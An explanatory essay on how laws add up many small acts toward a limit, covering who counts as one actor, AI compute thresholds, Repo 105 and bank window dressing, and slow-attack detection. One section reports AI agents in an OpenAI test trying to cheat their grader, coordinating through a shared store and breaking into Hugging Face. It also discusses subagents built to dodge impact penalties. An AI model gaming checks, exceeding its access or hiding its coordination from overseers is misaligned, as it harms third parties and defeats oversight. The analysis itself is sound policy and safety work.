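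The legal scholar Christian Tams, quoted in Just Security, warned that the doctrine could become an "open-ended license to use force". In the South China Sea, for example, if years of water cannon use and ramming counted as one armed attack, they might justify a military response that no single incident would, and the Philippines could ask the United States to join in. Each side could also start its count at a different incident and claim that the other had attacked first. The requirements of necessity and proportionality reduce this danger but don't remove it, because a state that counts more attacks can also claim that a larger response is proportionate. But if states could never add attacks together, an aggressor could keep each raid just below the threshold indefinitely.

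### Cyber campaigns run by AI agents

Just Security proposes extending this reasoning to cyberattacks, including those by AI agents. Ransomware gangs, which lock victims' data and demand payment, claimed 6,883 attacks in 2025, and governments increasingly use such groups for political ends. If a state helps a gang attack 500 small firms and each loses €20,000, each attack may be too minor to violate the victim state's sovereignty, even though the total damage is €10 million. Canada already accepts that a series of cyber activities can violate sovereignty even when no single one would.

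In response to Tams, the article separates lesser wrongs from armed attacks. A finding that a campaign violated sovereignty does not by itself give the victim a right to use force. The proposal is therefore safer than the accumulation doctrine, but the victim could still take countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful. According to the article, a loose test could let states combine unrelated incidents to justify countermeasures.

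The victim must therefore show that the incidents form a series. Belgium's official position is that the incidents must be linked in time, source and cause, and Singapore's mentions attackers who act in concert, but neither courts nor governments have settled how close the links must be. AI agents could make the links harder to prove, because each may develop its own way of working. In July 2026 researchers reported what they called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, in which an agent recovered from a failed login step in 31 seconds. One operator could run many such agents against different victims at once.

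Investigators would also have to trace the agents to a state. In another July incident, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, using about 17,600 recorded actions. The intrusion was unintended and came from a private company's test. Article 15 would not cover the agents' actions unless a state was responsible for them, however many there were.

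## Who counts as one actor

Anyone who can pass for several actors can defeat an aggregation rule. If the rule allows each party up to T, a person acting through m parties that it treats as separate can do up to m × T. LVMH relied on this when it spread its Hermès swaps among several banks. A longer lookback window doesn't help, because no party's total ever exceeds T.

Lawmakers mainly use four tests to decide which parties count as one actor. They look at who owns the parties, who can control them, whether they agreed to act together, and who benefits from what they do.

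### Ownership and control

US merger law relies mostly on ownership. A buyer traces its chain of owners up to its *ultimate parent*, the person or company that nobody else controls. Everything under the same ultimate parent counts as one buyer. Control of a company normally means holding at least 50% of its voting shares or having a contractual right to appoint at least half of its directors, so lawyers can usually determine who controls a company by reading documents.

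This test misses many investment funds. Suppose a private equity firm manages five funds, and no investor has a right to half the profits of any of them. Each fund is then its own ultimate parent, although the same managers choose what all five buy. If each fund buys $100 million of shares in the same company, none exceeds the $134 million threshold, yet the managers have directed purchases of $500 million. In 2020 the FTC proposed counting such funds together, but it left this out of its 2024 overhaul of the notification form.

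EU competition law puts more weight on who holds power in practice. It treats several companies as a *single economic unit* if one of them has decisive influence over how the others behave. The courts presume such influence when a parent company owns all of a subsidiary, unless the parent disproves it. In 2021 the Court of Justice applied this presumption to Goldman Sachs, whose funds had held all the voting rights in the cable maker Prysmian but not all of its shares. This made the bank jointly liable for about €37 million in fines for Prysmian's part in a cartel.

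A test of practical control would probably catch the five funds. But it would miss three independent wholesalers who agree to buy up a scarce metal, because none of them can give the others orders.

### Agreement and benefit

An agreement test counts the wholesalers as one actor. The US "group" test for share stakes is one example, and Britain's Takeover Code has another. Lawyers say parties are *acting in concert* when they cooperate in a way that makes the law treat them as one. Under the British code, an informal understanding is enough. The test's weakness is that it requires proof, and people who want to avoid a limit seldom write their understanding down.

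US tax law avoids the question by assuming that certain people share their gains. Under one set of rules, a person counts as owning the shares of her spouse, children, grandchildren and parents. If she owns at least half of a company by value, she also counts as owning a proportionate part of its shares in other companies. These rules apply, for example, when deciding whether a company's purchase of its own shares is really a dividend.

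Suppose a woman owns 20 of a firm's 100 shares, her son owns 25, and a company in which she has a 60% stake owns 30. She counts as owning 20 + 25 + 18 = 63 shares, a majority, and nobody has to prove that she and her son had a plan. These rules treat a father and daughter as one even if they haven't spoken for ten years, but they don't cover brothers and sisters, even those who share everything.

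| Test | Parties count together if | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | One owner holds at least half of each | Five funds with the same managers |
| Control | One party can direct the others | Wholesalers who cooperate as equals |
| Agreement | They have an understanding | Firms that act alike without one |
| Benefit | The law assumes they share gains | Sisters, or friends who split the profit |

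### Parallel conduct without agreement

Separate parties often do the same thing at the same time for their own reasons. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the complaint should be dismissed because each company could have had its own good reasons to stay in its territory.

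The value of parallel conduct as evidence depends on the ratio

P(same conduct, if they agreed) / P(same conduct, if they did not).

If the wholesale price of petrol jumps, two neighbouring stations might have a 95% chance of raising their prices on the same day if they have agreed to, and a 90% chance if they haven't. The ratio is 1.06, so the price rises are almost no evidence of an agreement. If both stations add exactly 37 cents on a day when nothing else has changed, the probabilities might be 50% and 1%, a ratio of 50.

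If a legislature dropped the requirement of an agreement and counted the combined total against everyone who acts alike, each firm's compliance would depend on what strangers did. A wholesaler who bought his usual amount of metal could break the limit because two others had bought theirs that morning.

### Cheap identities and copies of one model

Setting up a company takes some time and money, but opening an online account may take only a minute, which makes it easier for one party to pose as many. The computer scientist John Douceur named this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and argued that a system can hardly ever prevent it without a central authority to vouch for identities.

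If a limit lets each account take L units worth v each, and a false account costs c, creating another account is profitable whenever vL > c. A service that gives every new user $20 worth of free computing loses money to anyone who can create accounts for $1. Charging $25 to open an account would remove the profit but also drive away most of the honest users. Checking passports is usually better, although some people will lend their names for a fee, just as friends will deposit cash on someone else's behalf.

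AI agents also reduce the labour involved, since one person can use a program to run 500 accounts that would once have needed a staff. Agents that are copies of one model may act alike without exchanging messages, because copies tend to reach similar conclusions when given the same instructions and situation.

Suppose 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of noticing a loophole, and serious harm occurs if 100 of them use it. If they think independently, about ten will notice it, and the chance of reaching 100 is negligible. Now suppose 1,000 identical copies of a model face the same situation, and the chance that the model notices the loophole is also 1%. The expected number is still ten, but either all the copies notice or none do, so the chance of serious harm is 1%. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their outputs are partly random and each copy receives different input.

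This weakens the agreement test. In the ratio above, the probability of the same conduct without an agreement is close to one for copies in the same situation, so their similar conduct is hardly evidence of an agreement.

### How OpenAI's agents coordinated in July 2026

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence of how agents form a group. Two staff members of METR, which tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated it at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents exchanged.

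OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, each on its own task from a cybersecurity test. Many of the tasks had no solution, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat the program they expected to grade them. Some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of those agents later joined the attack.

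One agent became a leading coordinator. During its active periods it sent roughly 10% of all assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with this agent. Agents with the same task also teamed up with what they called their "exact duplicates".

But orders explain only part of this. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, 21 mentioned helping the others, and 97 wanted information about the grading program or access to it. An AI model sorted the agents into these overlapping categories, and the investigators didn't have time to check the results carefully.

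The four tests give different results here:

- OpenAI owned and ran all the agents, so a limit on the total for each operator would have covered all 1,200. A separate limit for each agent would have allowed 1,200 times as much.
- No single agent controlled the rest, so a control test applied among the agents would have found several overlapping teams.
- An agreement test would have worked for most of them because they left written messages, but some cases are unclear. One agent announced a plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. It is hard to say whether the agents that hadn't replied were party to it.
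- A test of benefit to each agent would have failed. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks because the results might help the others. One agent pressed another to keep its promise to do so, arguing that this would save hundreds.

The agents also had trouble telling one another apart. On 13 July one reported that it had accidentally impersonated another, and some then began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. Signatures can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who is responsible for that holder or whether two keys belong to different agents.

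A little evidence suggests that agents can have the same idea independently. One agent created a personal mailbox on the message board, and about five hours later another agent did much the same. Wijk and colleagues believe the second didn't copy the first. But both faced the same overcrowded board, so this is weak evidence of how often agents would act alike with no channel between them.

The investigation had other limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could redact non-public information, and the investigators had agreed with the company to answer only seven questions. The investigators' records also left out a small fraction of the agents' communication. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the team, mentions several active communication platforms, so a list of members drawn from one of them would be incomplete. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of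 the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, worries that in future no single agent's record will make coordination obvious.

### Identifiers and subagents

Some researchers want to make agents easier to trace. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier that people dealing with it could use to look up information about it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that show which person an agent acts for and what that person has allowed it to do.

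For an aggregation rule, an agent's link to a person or company matters more than its own identifier. If one user runs 500 agents with 500 identifiers, a service must be able to trace them all to that user. Monitors that keep records by user account must also be able to do this. A service could make all unidentified agents share one allowance so that nobody gains by hiding their identity, but a single attacker could then use up the allowance for everyone else.

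Agents can also start other agents, called *subagents*, to do part of a job. Suppose a company lets an agent spend $250 a day, and the agent starts three subagents with the same limit. Together they can spend $1,000. The obvious remedy is to charge each subagent's spending to the agent that started it:

total(agent) = its own spending + the totals of all its subagents ≤ $250.

Liability law has no equally simple rule. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent starts several subagents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the programs. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction, and the developer can say it sells a general-purpose tool. The paper proposes a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved. A court would examine each system's goals, its ability to predict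 results and its safeguards as evidence of human fault, then divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

That may suit a court with months to study a finished case. A spending limit has to work before the next purchase, so automatic charging is better there, though sometimes unfair to a user whose agent did something he couldn't have foreseen. Mukherjee and Chang mention a Roman precedent for a middle course. A master who let a slave manage a fund was fully liable for business done on his orders, but for other business only up to the value of the fund.

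Counting subagents' actions toward the agent that started them would not have been enough in July. The agents recruited others that they hadn't started, so tracing who started each agent would have linked them only through OpenAI. If the recruits had belonged to different companies, this tracing would have found no link.

Subagents cause a related problem for *impact penalties*, which are deductions from an AI system's reward for large side effects. One version, attainable utility preservation, measures how far an action changes the agent's own ability to pursue various other goals. For goal i, it depends on

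|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could do on that goal, s is the current state, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent could get round such penalties by building a subagent.

Suppose an agent that can move 10 boxes a day builds a machine that can move 100. If the machine obeys the agent, the agent can now move 110 boxes a day, and a penalty on changes in its ability will be large. If the agent builds the machine to ignore its orders and carry out the original plan, the agent's own ability stays at 10 and the penalty is close to zero, even though the machine still moves 100 boxes a day. Designers could add the machine's abilities to the agent's, but they would need a definition of "subagent" that covers machines, copies of the agent and perhaps people whom the agent has persuaded to help.

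### How AI laws add up revenue and computing power

AI statutes already contain aggregation rules, although these cover developers and models rather than what agents do. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the strictest duties in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, apply to "large frontier developers". These duties include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer of very large models counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

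An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue therefore can't escape these duties if its parent earns $10 billion. The definition sets no percentage for control. The law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests that affiliates might include major investors, depending on how much power they have.

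SB 53 also adds up the computing power used for training. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer. If a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for the first training run and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the threshold. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a model it already covered, according to a California Assembly analysis.

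SB 53 seems to deal less completely with separate companies. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and it mentions affiliates only in connection with revenue. If one company does the first 6 × 10²⁵ operations and an unrelated company does the other 5 × 10²⁵, the definition, read literally, covers neither. Two subsidiaries of one parent might make the same argument, although a court could well reject it. From 2027 a state department must review the definitions every year, so the legislature will have regular chances to fix this.

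The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts, or has others do on its behalf, as development of the same model. A provider therefore can't restart the count by giving each version a new name. If it merges existing models, the computation used to train each one counts too.

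When a smaller model learns from a larger "parent" model, a technique called *distillation*, the guidelines do not count the operations used to train the parent. A company could use 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a parent that it never sells, then 5 × 10²⁴ to produce a smaller model from it, and count only the second figure for the smaller model. The European Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, which partly closes the gap.

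A company that modifies another company's model counts as a separate provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes this threshold as a presumption, with other changes judged case by case.

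Suppose training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and five unrelated companies in turn each add 0.9 × 10²⁵. Together they add 4.5 × 10²⁵, more than the original training, but none of them passes a third of the original amount. If the first provider had hired them to do the same work, all of it would count. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the guidelines aren't binding but will guide enforcement, and the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026.

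### What would settle which test works for agents

It seems best to start by treating agents as one actor when the same operator runs them and can switch them off. This rule would have covered every agent in the July incident without anyone having to interpret their messages. It is weaker when agents in a group have different operators. We can't tell from the July incident how serious that weakness is, because all the agents belonged to one company.

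Researchers could find out by giving several hundred agents access to a simulated stock of 1,000 doses of a medicine, letting each agent take up to ten, and treating any total above 600 as harmful. Across many runs, they would vary whether the agents were copies of one model, worked for the same user, and could exchange messages. They would then apply each test to the records and count how often it missed a harmful total and how often it grouped unrelated agents.

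If harmful totals arose mainly when agents could communicate, it would make sense to keep their messages and count agents as one actor when they had agreed to act together. That test would be useless if copies of a model with different users emptied the stock just as often without communicating. Counting all copies of a model as one actor would catch them, but it would also add together the purchases of perhaps millions of strangers who use the same product.

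In that case, it would be better to count the total taken from the stock, regardless of who takes it, much as Ireland could have counted all the planting in a valley. Nobody would then have to decide which buyers count as one actor. But this works only where the harm occurs in one place and can be measured, and an honest buyer who comes late may find that others have already used up the limit.

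## How far back a count must reach

After deciding whose acts to add together, lawmakers must decide how long each act counts toward the total. The lookback windows in earlier sections range from one business day for US cash deposits to three years for Australian mergers. Anyone who waits longer than the window between acts starts again with a total of zero.

### What each kind of window allows

If a rule limits spending to $10,000 per calendar month, someone can spend $10,000 on 31 January and another $10,000 on 1 February, twice the limit in two days. The taxpayers in Justice Ginsburg's example used the same gap when they made one gift on 31 December and another the next morning.

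A rolling window closes that gap because it always covers the last 30 days. After spending $10,000 on 31 January, the same person must wait 30 days before spending any more. But someone who steadily spends at the limit can still spend about $121,700 a year ($10,000 × 365/30).

A longer window reduces that rate only if the limit stays the same. If lawmakers extend the window to a year and raise the limit to $121,700, the yearly rate doesn't change, and someone can spend the whole amount in one afternoon. A rule can control both bursts and slow accumulation by combining a short window with a long one.

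A third method is to let each act lose weight gradually. If the record S shrinks by 1% a day and x is the day's spending, the rule is

S(today) = 0.99 × S(yesterday) + x(today) ≤ 10,000.

Once the record reaches $10,000, it falls by $100 overnight, so the person can spend $100 a day forever. A rolling window of 100 days would allow the same long-run rate, but a large payment would drop out of it all at once. Here, a payment of $10,000 still counts as about $5,000 after 69 days and about $255 after a year.

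| Rule, with a limit of $10,000 | Most in two days | Steady rate per year | Most in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar month | $20,000 | $120,000 | No limit |
| Rolling 30 days | $10,000 | About $121,700 | No limit |
| Record that shrinks by 1% a day | $10,100 | $36,500 | No limit |
| Lifetime count | $10,000 | None once the limit is reached | $10,000 |

The first three rules limit how fast the total grows but not how large it gets. Over ten years, the rolling window allows about $1.2 million and the shrinking record about $375,000. Only a lifetime count, in which old acts never drop out, limits the total.

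### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

Some limits apply to what someone holds, and officials or investors check the holding only on certain dates. People can therefore reduce the holding just before a check and restore it afterwards.

Lehman Brothers, a US investment bank, did this before it went bankrupt in September 2008. The bankruptcy examiner described the method in detail (Valukas 2010, *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*). From mid-2007, investors and other market observers wanted investment banks to reduce their leverage, roughly the ratio of a bank's assets to its own funds. Lehman could have sold some of its property loans, but only at a large loss.

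Lehman instead used a type of *repo* (repurchase agreement), in which a bank hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back shortly afterwards at a slightly higher price. A repo is in effect a secured loan, and banks normally record it as one. In a "Repo 105" deal, Lehman handed over at least $105 in securities for every $100 in cash, and because of this larger margin it recorded the deal as a sale.

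Suppose a bank has $340 billion of assets and $20 billion of its own funds, so its leverage is 17. It "sells" $40 billion of securities in this way and uses the cash to repay other debts. It now reports $300 billion of assets and a leverage of 15, although it has promised to buy the securities back. Lehman usually bought its securities back after seven to ten days, when the new quarter had begun.

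| Quarter ending | Repo 105 deals outstanding | Reported leverage | Leverage without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor had noted that a change of 0.1 in this ratio was usually material. The amount fell sharply between the reporting dates, and on 14 March 2008, two weeks after the February peak, it was $12.75 billion.

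The timing alone suggests that Lehman wanted to improve its accounts, and the cost makes this hard to doubt. Lehman could have borrowed against the same securities more cheaply through ordinary repos. The day before the February quarter closed, a manager who needed to remove another $2 billion told a colleague that cost was irrelevant.

Lehman also had internal rules to limit the peaks. Managers were supposed to keep the amount at any time near 80% of the month-end figure, and the month-end figure below 120% of the daily average. A former financial controller said the rules were meant to ensure the deals had a legitimate business purpose. Valukas saw no reason for them except to avoid attention, and found that the average daily amount was below the 80% level in every month that ended a quarter. Still, comparing a reported figure with the daily average is a good test for manipulation. Investors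 couldn't apply it because Lehman never disclosed the deals, and its directors and regulators didn't know about them either.

Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence for a claim that Lehman's reports were misleading even if the deals complied with the accounting standard. He did not decide whether they complied.

### Smaller banks at the end of the quarter

Regulators later closed the accounting loophole and introduced a worldwide minimum for a bank's capital as a share of its total exposures, with a recommended level of 3%, according to American Banker's *Banks may be using Lehman-style trick to disguise their debt*. This measure is also called the leverage ratio, but here a higher figure is safer. A bank can raise it for a few days without an accounting trick by letting ordinary repos expire before the reporting date and borrowing again afterwards, which regulators call *window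 dressing*.

*Window dressing of regulatory metrics* (Bassi, Behn and colleagues) studies daily repo data for 36 large euro area banks from September 2016 to June 2021. The banks cut the repos on their balance sheets by about 12.5% (€66 billion) before quarter-ends and by up to 25% (€132 billion) before year-ends.

Two-week repos began to fall ten or eleven trading days before the reporting date, one-week repos five or six days before it, and overnight repos only in the last two days. Each type began to fall roughly when a new contract would still be open on the reporting date. A seasonal fall in business wouldn't explain this timing, though it could explain some of the decline. Banks with low leverage ratios also cut their repos more than banks with high ones. Together, these patterns are strong evidence that the banks were managing their reported figures.

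Regulators also use year-end figures to score the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure could do, and a higher score can mean a higher capital requirement. *Closing the blinds on banks' window dressing*, a blog post for the European Central Bank (ECB) by Bassi, Behn and colleagues (2024), reports that scores based on year-end data may be up to 15% lower than scores from other times of the year. The post cites estimates that window dressing let up to 13 banks reduce their requirements between 2014 and 2020, and that three of these avoided being classed as globally important.

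The scores are relative, so one bank's window dressing also changes the other banks' scores. If four equal banks each have a 25% share of some activity and one temporarily shrinks by a fifth, its share falls to about 21% and each of the others rises to about 26%.

Banks dispute some of this evidence. *GSIB scores and window dressing*, by the Financial Services Forum, an association of large US banks, finds no clear case of systematic window dressing in US data from 2018 to 2023. A year-end dip alone doesn't prove window dressing. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, attribute only about half of the year-end fall in privately traded derivatives to the scoring rules, though that half is 3% to 5% of global activity.

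### Averages and other remedies

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed in March 2024 that the scores should use averages over the year. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) favours daily averages but also asks about month-end and quarter-end ones. To see the difference, suppose a bank's exposure is normally 100 but falls to 80 for ten days around each date it chooses:

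| Figure the regulator uses | Bank shrinks at year-end | Bank shrinks every quarter-end | Bank shrinks every month-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Average of quarter-ends | 95 | 80 | 80 |
| Average of month-ends | 98.3 | 93.3 | 80 |
| Daily average | 99.5 | 97.8 | 93.4 |

If the average covers only a few known dates, a bank can still window-dress by shrinking on each of them, though this is more tedious. A daily average gives the bank credit only for the days on which it really was smaller. Finadium reports that swings in repo borrowing are especially pronounced for banks from places where the leverage ratio depends on quarter-end figures, which is some evidence that the choice of dates matters in practice.

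Daily figures cost more to produce, and some assets are hard to value every day. The Committee has considered less frequent averages for these assets, but warns that banks might then concentrate their window dressing in them. The trade group SIFMA reasonably asks for monthly averages for derivatives, because banks periodically cancel offsetting contracts and a daily average would include temporary build-ups (SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*). Its request for quarter-end averages of cross-border claims is harder to defend, because banks would have only four dates a year to prepare for.

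SIFMA was responding to a similar US proposal, on which the Federal Reserve took comments until June 2026. The Basel Committee had suggested starting in January 2027, but its 2025 assessment still used year-end data, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025).

Averages can also hide peaks. A bank whose exposure is 50 for half the year and 150 for the other half has an average exposure of 100. If a single day at 150 is dangerous, regulators need a cap that applies every day.

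Regulators could instead pick a date at random after the year has ended. A bank that shrinks for ten days each quarter would have only an 11% chance of the date falling on one of those days. But an honest bank might happen to be unusually large on that date, so picking ten dates would be fairer. The bank would still have to keep the records needed to work out its figures for any day.

Regulators could instead set a *holding period*, treating any security that a bank sells and buys back within 90 days as if it had never left the balance sheet. This would have caught Repo 105, but not a bank that lets one repo expire and later arranges another with different securities. A bank could also wait 91 days to buy the securities back, although its balance sheet would then really have been smaller for a whole quarter.

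Supervisors can also look at why a figure changed. In December 2023 the ECB's supervisors imposed extra capital requirements on several banks, partly because the banks' leverage ratios varied strongly around reporting dates. This approach can address evasion methods that no fixed rule mentions. It works best alongside averages, because supervisors need frequent data to notice the pattern.

### When old acts should stop counting

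Only a lifetime count limits the total, but few rules use one. The main reason is that honest people would reach the limit too, just as many small shops would if banks added up their cash deposits over a year. A lifetime count is useful only where ordinary use over many years stays well below a dangerous total.

Permanent records also have disadvantages for the people in them. A lifetime total is only one number to store, but nobody can check or correct it without the records behind it. Purchase records could reveal someone's illnesses, travels and politics. Someone who used up his allowance at 20 would have none at 60, however he had behaved since. A company's old acts may be poor evidence about it if it has new owners and managers, and inflation makes a dollar total spanning several decades hard to interpret.

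These are good reasons to let old acts expire when the record serves mainly to judge the actor. They are weaker when the record measures damage, because a change of owner doesn't undo the damage. Expiry also favours patient actors, such as the French investor who creeps towards a majority over twenty years.

The best guide to how far back a count must reach is how fast the harm goes away. Suppose a lake can safely hold 10,000 kilograms of a pollutant and clears 1% of it a day. A record of discharges that also shrinks by 1% a day matches the amount in the lake, and a factory can safely discharge 100 kilograms a day indefinitely. If the lake clears only 0.1% a day, the same discharge builds up towards 100,000 kilograms, ten times the safe amount, while the record, still shrinking by 1% a day, never exceeds its 10,000-kilogram limit. If the lake never clears, the pollutant keeps increasing by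 36,500 kilograms a year.

Windows and shrinking records therefore suit harms that fade, such as noise, an overloaded network or a pollutant that breaks down. The record should fade no faster than the harm. Permanent counts suit harms that last, such as digging up a peat bog or leaking personal data. A contractor allowed to copy 100 customer records a day can have 36,500 after a year, and the company can't take them back.

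For lasting harms, it is often better to keep a count for the thing at risk, as with the stock of medicine in the previous section, because then nobody has to keep a lifetime file on each person. For example, the company could limit the total number of different customer records that leave its database.

Where the count has to follow a person, old acts could lose most of their weight but not all of it. Suppose the amount counted for each act gradually falls to a tenth of the original and stays there. Under a $10,000 limit, someone who has spent $10,000 eventually regains $9,000 of his allowance, but he can never spend more than $100,000 in his lifetime.

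## Whether slow and scattered steps can be detected

A long record of someone's acts is useful only if a person or program can recognise an attack in it. Computer security specialists have dealt with this problem for decades. A *low-and-slow attack* is an intrusion spread over so much time, or so many sources, that no short interval looks abnormal.

Many intrusion detectors count events per interval, so they miss attackers who act slowly enough to stay below the threshold. In a port scan, for example, an outsider tries one network address after another in search of a vulnerable machine. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) describes an early detector that flagged any source that contacted more than 15 machines within a set time, and the open-source detector Snort, which by default flagged a source that contacted five within 60 seconds.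 A scanner that tries four addresses a minute never triggers Snort's rule, yet can cover all 131,836 addresses of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one of the study's two sites, in about 23 days.

### Putting the pieces back together

Some attacks are scattered across packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Many detectors search for a *signature*, a string of bytes known from earlier attacks. A detector that inspects each packet alone misses a signature that begins in one packet and ends in the next. The standard remedy is for the detector to reassemble the data, as the receiving computer does, before searching it. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025) point out that the pieces can overlap and that operating systems differ in how they reassemble them when they do. If the detector reassembles them differently from the computer it protects, it may search a different message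 from the one that computer receives.

Reassembly also takes memory. *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly* (Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi, 2006) reports that industry standards required keeping records of a million connections at once. A detector can't quickly discard the record of a connection that has gone quiet, because the rest of the attack may arrive much later.

Their own design splits the signature instead. A sender must then either put at least one whole piece in a packet, where a quick search finds it, or send unusually small or out-of-order packets, which the detector diverts to a slower, complete check. They estimate that this needs about a tenth of the usual processing and storage, but it depends on some restrictive assumptions, including a change to the receiving computers' software. The idea is useful outside networks too, because very fine splitting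 can itself look unusual, as a bundle of consecutively numbered money orders does to a bank clerk.

### Testing after every event

Jung and colleagues dropped the time window. A scanner searching blindly mostly hits addresses where nothing answers, whereas ordinary visitors usually know where they are going. The researchers assumed that an honest source reaches a working service on 80% of its attempts at new addresses, and a scanner on 20%. After each attempt their detector updates the ratio

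Λ = P(results so far, if a scanner) / P(results so far, if honest).

A failure multiplies Λ by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a success multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The statistician Abraham Wald's theory of *sequential testing*, in which the tester decides after every observation whether to stop, sets the thresholds. For a 1% false-alarm rate and a 99% detection rate, the detector flags a source when Λ reaches 0.99/0.01 = 99 and clears it when Λ falls to 1/99. Since 4³ is 64 and 4⁴ is 256, it flags a source as soon as failures outnumber successes by four. In theory, a scanner gets 5.4 attempts on average, whether they take a minute or a day, because the formula doesn't include time.

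The study compared three detectors on a day of traffic at the Berkeley laboratory:

| Detector | Known scanners caught, of 121 | Average addresses tried before detection | Suspected scanners caught, of 692 | Harmless sources flagged, of 2,811 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 121 | 4.0 | 659 | 30 |
| Bro (20 addresses) | 121 | 21.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Snort (5 addresses in 60 seconds) | 63 | 16.8 | 28 | 57 |

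The way the scanners were chosen weakens some of these results. Bro was bound to find all 121 known scanners because it had flagged them in the first place. The suspected scanners were sources that had failed on at least 80% of the machines they tried, which is close to what the sequential test measures, and the researchers call their argument nearly circular. The best evidence is the comparison between the sequential test and Snort on the known scanners, since neither had helped to choose them.

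The test has weaknesses. It keeps a record for every source, so a flood of fake sources can fill its memory. Someone who already knows some working addresses can offset failures with successes. The test also treats each network address as a separate actor, so it misses a scan divided among many addresses that each try only one or two machines. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, by Alsaleh and van Oorschot, examines networks where machines and services come and go, which makes honest visitors fail more often. If honest visitors succeeded only 60% of the time, a scanner would get about 13 attempts on average instead of 5.4.

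A study of 24-hour logs cannot show how well the test finds scans that last for weeks. An earlier system, SPICE, kept packets for days or weeks and looked for links among them, including packets from different sources, but Jung and colleagues note that it needed far more computing than the test.

### How many events a small change takes

A failed connection is a strong clue, but many slow attacks leave weaker ones. For example, an employee might copy slightly more files each day than the job requires.

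Suppose the size of each event varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker raises the average by δ. After n events the total has risen by nδ, while the random noise in it has a standard deviation of √n. To miss only 1% of attacks and wrongly flag only 1% of honest records, the rise must be about 4.65 times the noise:

nδ ≥ 4.65√n, or n ≥ 21.6/δ².

With δ at 0.1, the detector needs about 2,160 events. If the attacker halves δ to 0.05, the detector needs about 8,640. If harm is proportional to the rise in the total, the attacker does 216 units of harm before detection at the larger step size (2,160 × 0.1) and 432 at the smaller one (8,640 × 0.05). Halving the step size therefore doubles the total harm, but takes the attacker four times as many events.

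An attacker limited to N events does the most harm by choosing δ so that detection comes at the last event. The total harm is then 4.65√N, which is 465 units over 10,000 events and 4,650 over a million. Checking the total is much better than checking each event alone, which would let harm grow in proportion to N, but only a budget would stop harm from growing with N.

A sequential test reaches a decision sooner on average, because it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With δ at 0.1 and the same error rates, it needs about 900 events. Halving δ still quadruples that number.

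The sequential test assumes that a source is either hostile or honest from the start. But someone may steal the password of an employee who has behaved well for five years, and her good record would then hide the thief's first few thousand acts. The *cumulative-sum test* prevents this by never letting the running total fall below zero:

C(new) = max(0, C(old) + the logarithm of the latest event's likelihood ratio).

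The test raises an alarm when C passes a chosen level h. If h is 13.8, false alarms are on average at least a million events apart, and the test detects a change of 0.1 within about 2,800 events on average. Rohloff and Basar used cumulative sums of such logarithms to detect epidemics of computer worms that spread by random scanning.

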